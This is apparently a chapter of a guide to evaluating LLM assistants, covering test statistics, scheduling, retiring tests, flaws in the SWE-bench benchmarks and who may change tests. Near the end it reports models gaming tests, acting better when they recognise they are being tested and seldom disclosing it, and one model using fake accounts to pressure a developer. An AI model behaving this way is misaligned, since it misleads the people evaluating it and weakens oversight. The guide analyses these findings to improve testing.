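Running each case several times averages out the variation between runs, but not the chance involved in which cases the team chose. Miller gives an example where the cases' chances of passing are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so the average pass rate is 50%. With 100 cases, the margin of error falls from ±9.8 points with one run per case to ±6.9 with four, and it can't fall below ±5.7 with any number of runs. Running 400 different cases once each takes the same number of runs as running 100 cases four times and reduces the margin to ±4.9, but the team has to write 300 more cases.

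An engineer comparing two versions should run both on the same cases and look at which verdicts changed. Suppose the old prompt passes 80 of 100 cases and the new one passes 86. If she treats the scores as separate samples, the improvement is 6 points ± 10.4. If she instead compares the results case by case and finds that eight changed from fail to pass and two from pass to fail, the margin shrinks to ± 6.1. This is still weak evidence of an improvement, since chance alone would split ten changes at least this unevenly about 11% of the time.

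Pairing and repeats work best together. Wang gives the smallest difference between two typical models that would stand out from chance on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems:

| Comparison | One run per problem | Average of many runs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 11 points | 8 points |
| Paired by problem | 8 points | 2–4 points |

Detecting a small improvement can be expensive. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an 80% chance of detecting an improvement on SWE-bench Verified requires about nine runs of each version for a two-point gain and about 36 for a one-point gain. At the prices Shi and colleagues list, the nine-run comparison would cost roughly $13,000 to $17,000.

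A few runs may be enough to get a good result even when they can't show which system is better. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of an agent and a model 52 times each on one task, which was to improve a program that predicts flight delays. When they compared pairings using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28–44% of the time. But rejecting any programs that broke the task's rules and keeping the best of three attempts reliably produced a better program.

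*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) suggests a third verdict, "inconclusive", for tests with too few runs to decide between pass and fail. If the lamp shop requires a 90% pass rate on a case, seven passes in ten runs would be a fail, because the top of the 95% confidence interval is just below 90%. Ten passes in ten runs would still be inconclusive, because the true rate could be as low as 72%. The case would need 35 passes in a row to put the whole interval above 90%.

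Few teams can afford 35 runs of every case. Bhardwaj also uses sequential testing, which ends the runs once the evidence is strong enough, and reports that it cut the number of runs by 78%. He was testing his own tool on three scenarios, so other teams may save less.

### How false alarms add up

If 200 independent checks each fail for no good reason 1% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. The average is two false alarms per run, which gives the 20 a day in the cost table.

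The shop can reduce these alarms by waiting for more evidence. The table compares three rules, assuming ten runs a day. The last column is for a real fault that makes one case fail in 20% of runs.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Days with a false alarm | Chance of catching the real fault that day |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure | Nearly 100% | 89% |
| A failure, then another on an immediate rerun | 18% | 34% |
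| Three failures of the same case in the day's ten runs | 2% | 32% |

The first rule catches the fault most often, but it also raises about 20 false alarms. The third takes longer but would still catch the fault within a week about 93% of the time. The shop can justify reading every failed trace for a failure as serious as a false refund claim, and it can use the third rule for everything else.

But failures aren't always independent. Anthropic warns that a shared limit, such as too little memory, can make many trials fail together. If the shop's test copy of the payment system stops responding, every refund case may fail at once. An engineer who sees dozens of new failures should therefore check the harness before the assistant.

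Alarms on live traffic involve a similar choice. hamel.dev recommends investigating when the lower end of a metric's confidence interval crosses the team's threshold. Suppose the shop wants a pass rate of at least 90% and 184 of 200 sampled conversations pass. The observed rate is 92%, but the interval runs from 87% to 95%, so the team would investigate under this rule. The rule catches problems early, but people will often end up investigating an assistant that is working well. Waiting until the whole interval is below 90% would waste less time, but more bad replies would reach customers before anyone investigated.

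### When to run which tests

hamel.dev weighs three things: what a test costs to run and maintain, whether it still finds failures, and how much harm the failure would do. For the lamp shop, that could lead to this schedule:

| When | What to run |
|---|---|
| Every change to the product | Code checks on staged conversations, once each |
| Before a release, and after any change to the model or prompt | The code checks and the judges, with several runs of important cases and a paired comparison with the current version |
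| Every night, even if nothing has changed | A small, fixed set of important cases |
| During live use | Code checks on every conversation and judges on a sample |
| Every week | A person reads some traces |

Even code checks need output from the assistant, so at 2 cents a conversation, each run of the full suite costs $4. Bhardwaj proposes avoiding this cost for some tests by running them on recorded traces. That works well for testing a new grader, but old traces can't show how the assistant will behave with a new prompt.

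The schedule should have exceptions. hamel.dev suggests running an expensive judge only about every two weeks if every example passes and the failure would do moderate harm. But it suggests running a judge before every release if it checks a legal assistant for leaks of confidential information, even if it never finds any. A judge that checks whether an assistant follows a new refund policy and currently fails every example should run as often as possible, because its results help the team fix the assistant.

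A provider's new model can improve the average score while breaking something important. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) recommends grouping tests by the kind of risk, setting a threshold for each group and blocking the new model if any group falls short. In a trial of this approach with 25 prompts on seven Claude models, code for databases and logins stayed fairly stable, but tasks that required a strict data format often broke. Similarly, a new model at the lamp shop could apologise better but make more false refund claims.

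Their trial was small, and they chose the thresholds by intuition. They also ran each prompt only three to five times, which is too few to show that a model is reliable. A model that passes 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing all five runs.

A release test can't stop an update that the provider doesn't announce. In the same trial, a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, although the model's name hadn't changed. Chishti and colleagues suspect a silent update, but ordinary variation could also explain it. Nightly runs would help the shop tell these apart, because they record how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

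Zhou (2026) warns in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that updating reference documents can also change an assistant's behaviour, even if the application's code stays the same. In regulated fields such as healthcare, a significant change may mean reassessing the product or notifying the regulator. The lamp shop has no such duty, but it should still rerun its refund judges whenever somebody edits the returns policy that the assistant reads.

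## Revising and retiring tests

A test that has passed every day for a year still takes resources to run, so someone will eventually ask whether to keep it. That decision depends partly on the test's purpose, which changes once the system starts passing it.

### From target to safeguard

Anthropic distinguishes capability tests from regression tests. Capability tests cover things the system mostly can't do yet, so they should start with a low pass rate. Regression tests cover things it already does, and nearly all of them should pass. Once the system passes a capability test reliably, the test can "graduate" to the regression suite.

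A single pass is a poor reason to move a test. Suppose the lamp shop's assistant passes a refund test in 70% of runs. If the shop moved that test after its first pass, ten runs a day would produce about three alarms. Requiring 20 passes in a row would almost certainly prevent the move, although a test that passes 90% of the time would still have about a one in eight chance of passing all 20.

The shop should also report capability and regression test results separately, as the video-editing company Descript does, because gains on capability tests can offset failures on regression tests in a combined score.

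Some tests need revising because the product has changed. If the shop extends its returns period from 30 days to 60, the test in which the assistant should refuse a late request may have the wrong expected answer. So when a test starts failing, the engineer should read the trace before deciding whether to fix the assistant or the test. If she edits the test, she should rerun it on the reference solution and the known-bad outputs.

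### When a test always passes

According to hamel.dev, a test that passes on every example provides no new information. The site suggests first trying to make the test harder, then running it less often or retiring it, starting with tests that use expensive LLM judges. Anthropic would keep the test in a regression suite that runs continuously.

They disagree less than this suggests. hamel.dev would still run an always-passing code check on every change because it costs so little, and Anthropic's advice doesn't distinguish between cheap and expensive regression tests. A team can settle most cases by estimating whether

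*r* × *H* × *c* > *K*

where *r* is the chance each month that the failure returns, *H* is the harm it would do before anyone noticed without the test, *c* is the chance that the test catches it, and *K* is the test's monthly cost. The table applies this to the staged refund check and to a judge that grades whether apologies sound sincere. All the figures are assumptions.

| | Refund check (code) | Apology judge |
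|---|---|---|
| Monthly cost | $18.50 (300 runs and three false alarms) | $344 (60,000 calls and 100 new labels) |
| Harm if the failure returns | $4,000 (200 customers at $20 each) | $500 |
| Chance of catching it | 90% | 60% |
| How often the failure must return to justify the cost | Once in 16 years | More than once a month |

The refund check is worth keeping, but the apology judge isn't, at least on this schedule. Running the judge once a month and renewing its labels twice a year would cost the shop about $42 a month, and the judge would then pay for itself if the failure returned about every seven months.

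A clean record can help the shop decide whether to retire the judge, but not the refund check. After 24 months without a relapse, the true relapse rate could still be as high as 12% a month. Even on the cheaper schedule, the judge is worth running only if the rate is at least 14%, so the shop could reasonably retire it. The shop would need about 48 years without a relapse to justify retiring the refund check on the same basis.

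This calculation treats every month alike, but failures are more likely to return when something changes. Chishti and colleagues cite a study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. A change in how the model formatted its answers could explain some of that drop, but that change would still have broken any product that ran the model's output unedited.

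Retired tests are therefore worth archiving and running again whenever the model changes. At 2 cents a conversation, running 60 archived tests would cost $1.20, plus the cost of any judge.

Making a test harder can also remove coverage of the simpler case. The shop could change the lamp test so that the customer has two orders and paid for one partly with a gift card. If the assistant failed the new test, the engineer wouldn't know whether it could still handle the simple refund. For a serious failure, it is safer to add the harder test and keep the easy one.

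### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

A saturated suite can make a better model look disappointing. According to Anthropic, the code-review company Qodo was initially unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's one-shot coding tests did not measure the model's improvement on longer tasks. Qodo built new tests in response.

SWE-bench Verified is a selection of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. Three engineers had independently reviewed each of the 1,699 candidate tasks, but the benchmark still had problems besides saturation. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark, and urged other developers to do the same.

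The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a detail that the description didn't mention. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name failed.
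- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra behaviour. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

These percentages correspond to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If those tasks were impossible and all the others were sound, the highest possible score would be about 84%, three points above the best model's. The audit left out tasks that o3 solved consistently, so it was unlikely to find tests that accept wrong answers. *SWE-ABS* and *UTBoost* found many such tests.

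But some models were passing tasks that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description hadn't clearly specified, and the model recalled in its reasoning that the real project had added it in a later version.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, which shows that they had seen those tasks in training. GPT-5 was given the correct fix and could have revealed parts of it, so OpenAI used another model to check for this. OpenAI published examples but not the number of affected tasks, so it is hard to tell how much the scores rose because of memorisation.

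OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. The Center for AI Safety also adopted the benchmark for its public dashboard, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. In July 2026, five months after recommending the benchmark, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

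| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro (public tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Best scores | 74.9% to 80.9% in six months | 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months |
| What OpenAI reviewed closely | 138 tasks that o3 often failed | 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged |
| Tasks it found broken | About 82 | 200 in a review by AI agents and a researcher, 249 in a review by engineers |

The best score on Pro, 80.3%, was higher than the share of sound tasks. A model with that score passes about 587 tasks, but only 482 to 531 were sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Tests that accept incomplete work could explain some of these passes, but each review found too few such tests to explain them all. In the other cases, the model probably guessed or remembered what the tests required. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing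 firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

OpenAI hasn't named a single successor. It wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. AI companies also report scores on private benchmarks, such as OpenAI's Expert-SWE. Ganhotra (2026) objects in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that nobody outside those companies can check the results. He argues for "no leaderboard without an audit trail", including for private benchmarks.

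Models are less likely to have seen private tests in training, so the lamp shop should keep its own tests off the public internet. But privacy wouldn't have prevented the flawed tests.

### Comparing scores from different versions of a suite

Replacing tests changes the score even if the system stays the same. As Jarmak points out, a higher score can come from an easier test. Suppose the lamp shop retires 60 tests that always pass and adds 40 difficult ones. It can compare the versions by running the current assistant on both, and doing the same with the next assistant:

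| | Old suite (200 tests) | New suite (180 tests) | Tests in both (140) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current assistant | 190 (95%) | 146 (81%) | 130 (93%) |
| Next assistant | 189 (94.5%) | 153 (85%) | 129 (92%) |

The next assistant does better on the new suite and about the same on the old one. All of its improvement is on the 40 new tests, where it passes 24 instead of 16. But someone who knew only that the score was 95% last month and 85% this month would think the assistant had become much worse.

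The shop can't convert old scores by subtracting a fixed number of points. The gap between the suites is 14 points for the current assistant and 9.5 for the next one, because the two assistants have different strengths. To compare a third assistant with these two, the shop has to run all three on the same suite.

An extra run of the old suite costs only $4, so the shop should keep the suite working for a while. The shop also has to make the comparison before the provider withdraws the current assistant's model. If only the grader has changed, the engineer can apply the old and new graders to the same saved outputs without running the assistant again.

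Audits raise the same problem. If the shop finds that ten tests are broken, it can report scores with and without them, as Ganhotra recommends for public benchmarks. It should also recalculate earlier scores without those tests, or the correction will look like progress.

For trends over a year or more, hamel.dev recommends adding product measures such as the share of customers who leave. The lamp shop could count how many customers write again to ask where their refund is. That number doesn't depend on which tests are in the suite, though it can change for other reasons, such as bank delays.

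### When a model recognises a test

A pass is weaker evidence if the model behaved well because it recognised the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) examined whether telling models they were being tested changed their behaviour, using a task designed to tempt them into taking a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%.

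peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used one task. It also shows what happens when someone tells a model about a test, which may differ from what happens when the model works it out for itself. Still, a suite that contained such a sentence would have made Fable 5.2 look far more trustworthy than one that didn't.

Anthropic's measurements suggest that awareness of tests increasingly affects what models do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites audits in which a judge, using readings of the model's internal state, linked awareness of a test to something the model did in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

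Even specialists can find it hard to establish why models improved. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested.

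Reading the traces may not show whether a model recognized that it was being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed that it knew in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns more generally that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

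These results come from tests of safety and cheating, so they don't show that a support assistant makes fewer false refund claims when it recognises a test. The lamp shop can check by running its staged conversations with and without a sentence saying they are a test. If the pass rate changes, the shop's usual scores may not reflect how the assistant treats real customers. An unchanged rate is less informative, because the model may have recognised the test both times.

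Staged conversations can also contain obvious clues that they are tests, such as a customer called "Test User" or the same order number every time. Building tests from real conversations, as *TraceDance* does with agent sessions, should remove some of these clues.

The shop can then compare the results with live traffic. If the assistant makes a false claim in 1% of live refund conversations, there is only about a 5% chance that 300 similar staged runs would contain none. Finding none would therefore suggest that the assistant recognises the tests or that the staged conversations are easier than the real ones. Either way, the shop should keep checking live conversations.

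### Who may change a test

Anthropic tried several ways of maintaining its suites and found it most effective to have a dedicated team run the shared infrastructure while product teams and subject experts write and run most of the tests. Anthropic also encourages product managers, customer success managers and salespeople to propose tests and write them with a coding agent.

Someone also has to respond when a test is wrong. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit that judged 15–24% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks unsolvable. The auditor reported the problem to the project and got no reply.

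The lamp shop doesn't need a dedicated team, but it does need rules for changing the suite:

| Change | Who may propose it | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Add a test | Anyone | The support lead confirms the right verdict, and the engineer checks that a good output passes and a bad one fails |
| Edit a grader or expected answer | The engineer or the support lead | The engineer runs the old and new versions on saved outputs, and the support lead reads every verdict that changed |
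| Retire a test | Anyone except a person whose release it is blocking | The support lead agrees and records the reason |

The exception in the last row matters because the easiest way to get a failing release through is to decide that the test is out of date. The test may be out of date, but someone with less at stake in the release should decide whether it is.

### What to record with each test

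Two years later, the engineer may have left, and her successor will find a test about order 4417 without knowing why it exists. A short record stored beside the test can explain this:

```yaml
test: refund-claimed-but-not-issued
original_failure: "Tells her the refund is done, nothing in the refunds table"
found: 1 March, in a live conversation
criterion: version 3, 23 March
graders: [refund_ok, reply_patterns]
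owner: support lead
last_real_catch: 14 September, after a change of model
last_rejected_known_bad_output: 1 December
status: regression test, runs on every change
```

hamel.dev recommends storing prompts in Git, a system that records every change to a file and who made it. Keeping the tests and their records there too would let the shop recover any earlier version of the suite.

Each result also needs a record of how it was produced. Chishti and colleagues log the model's name and the time of the run, and Jarmak links each verdict to the versions of the output and grader and to the test environment. Without these details, an engineer who sees a test fail for the first time in months can't easily work out what changed.

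The date a test last caught a real mistake is useful when deciding whether to retire it, but it can mislead in two ways. The test may have caught nothing because it can no longer detect mistakes, so the record also includes the last time it rejected a known-bad output. Engineers also often run tests before sharing their work and fix any failures without telling anyone. If the harness records only nightly and release runs, a test that catches a mistake every week could appear to have caught nothing for a year.
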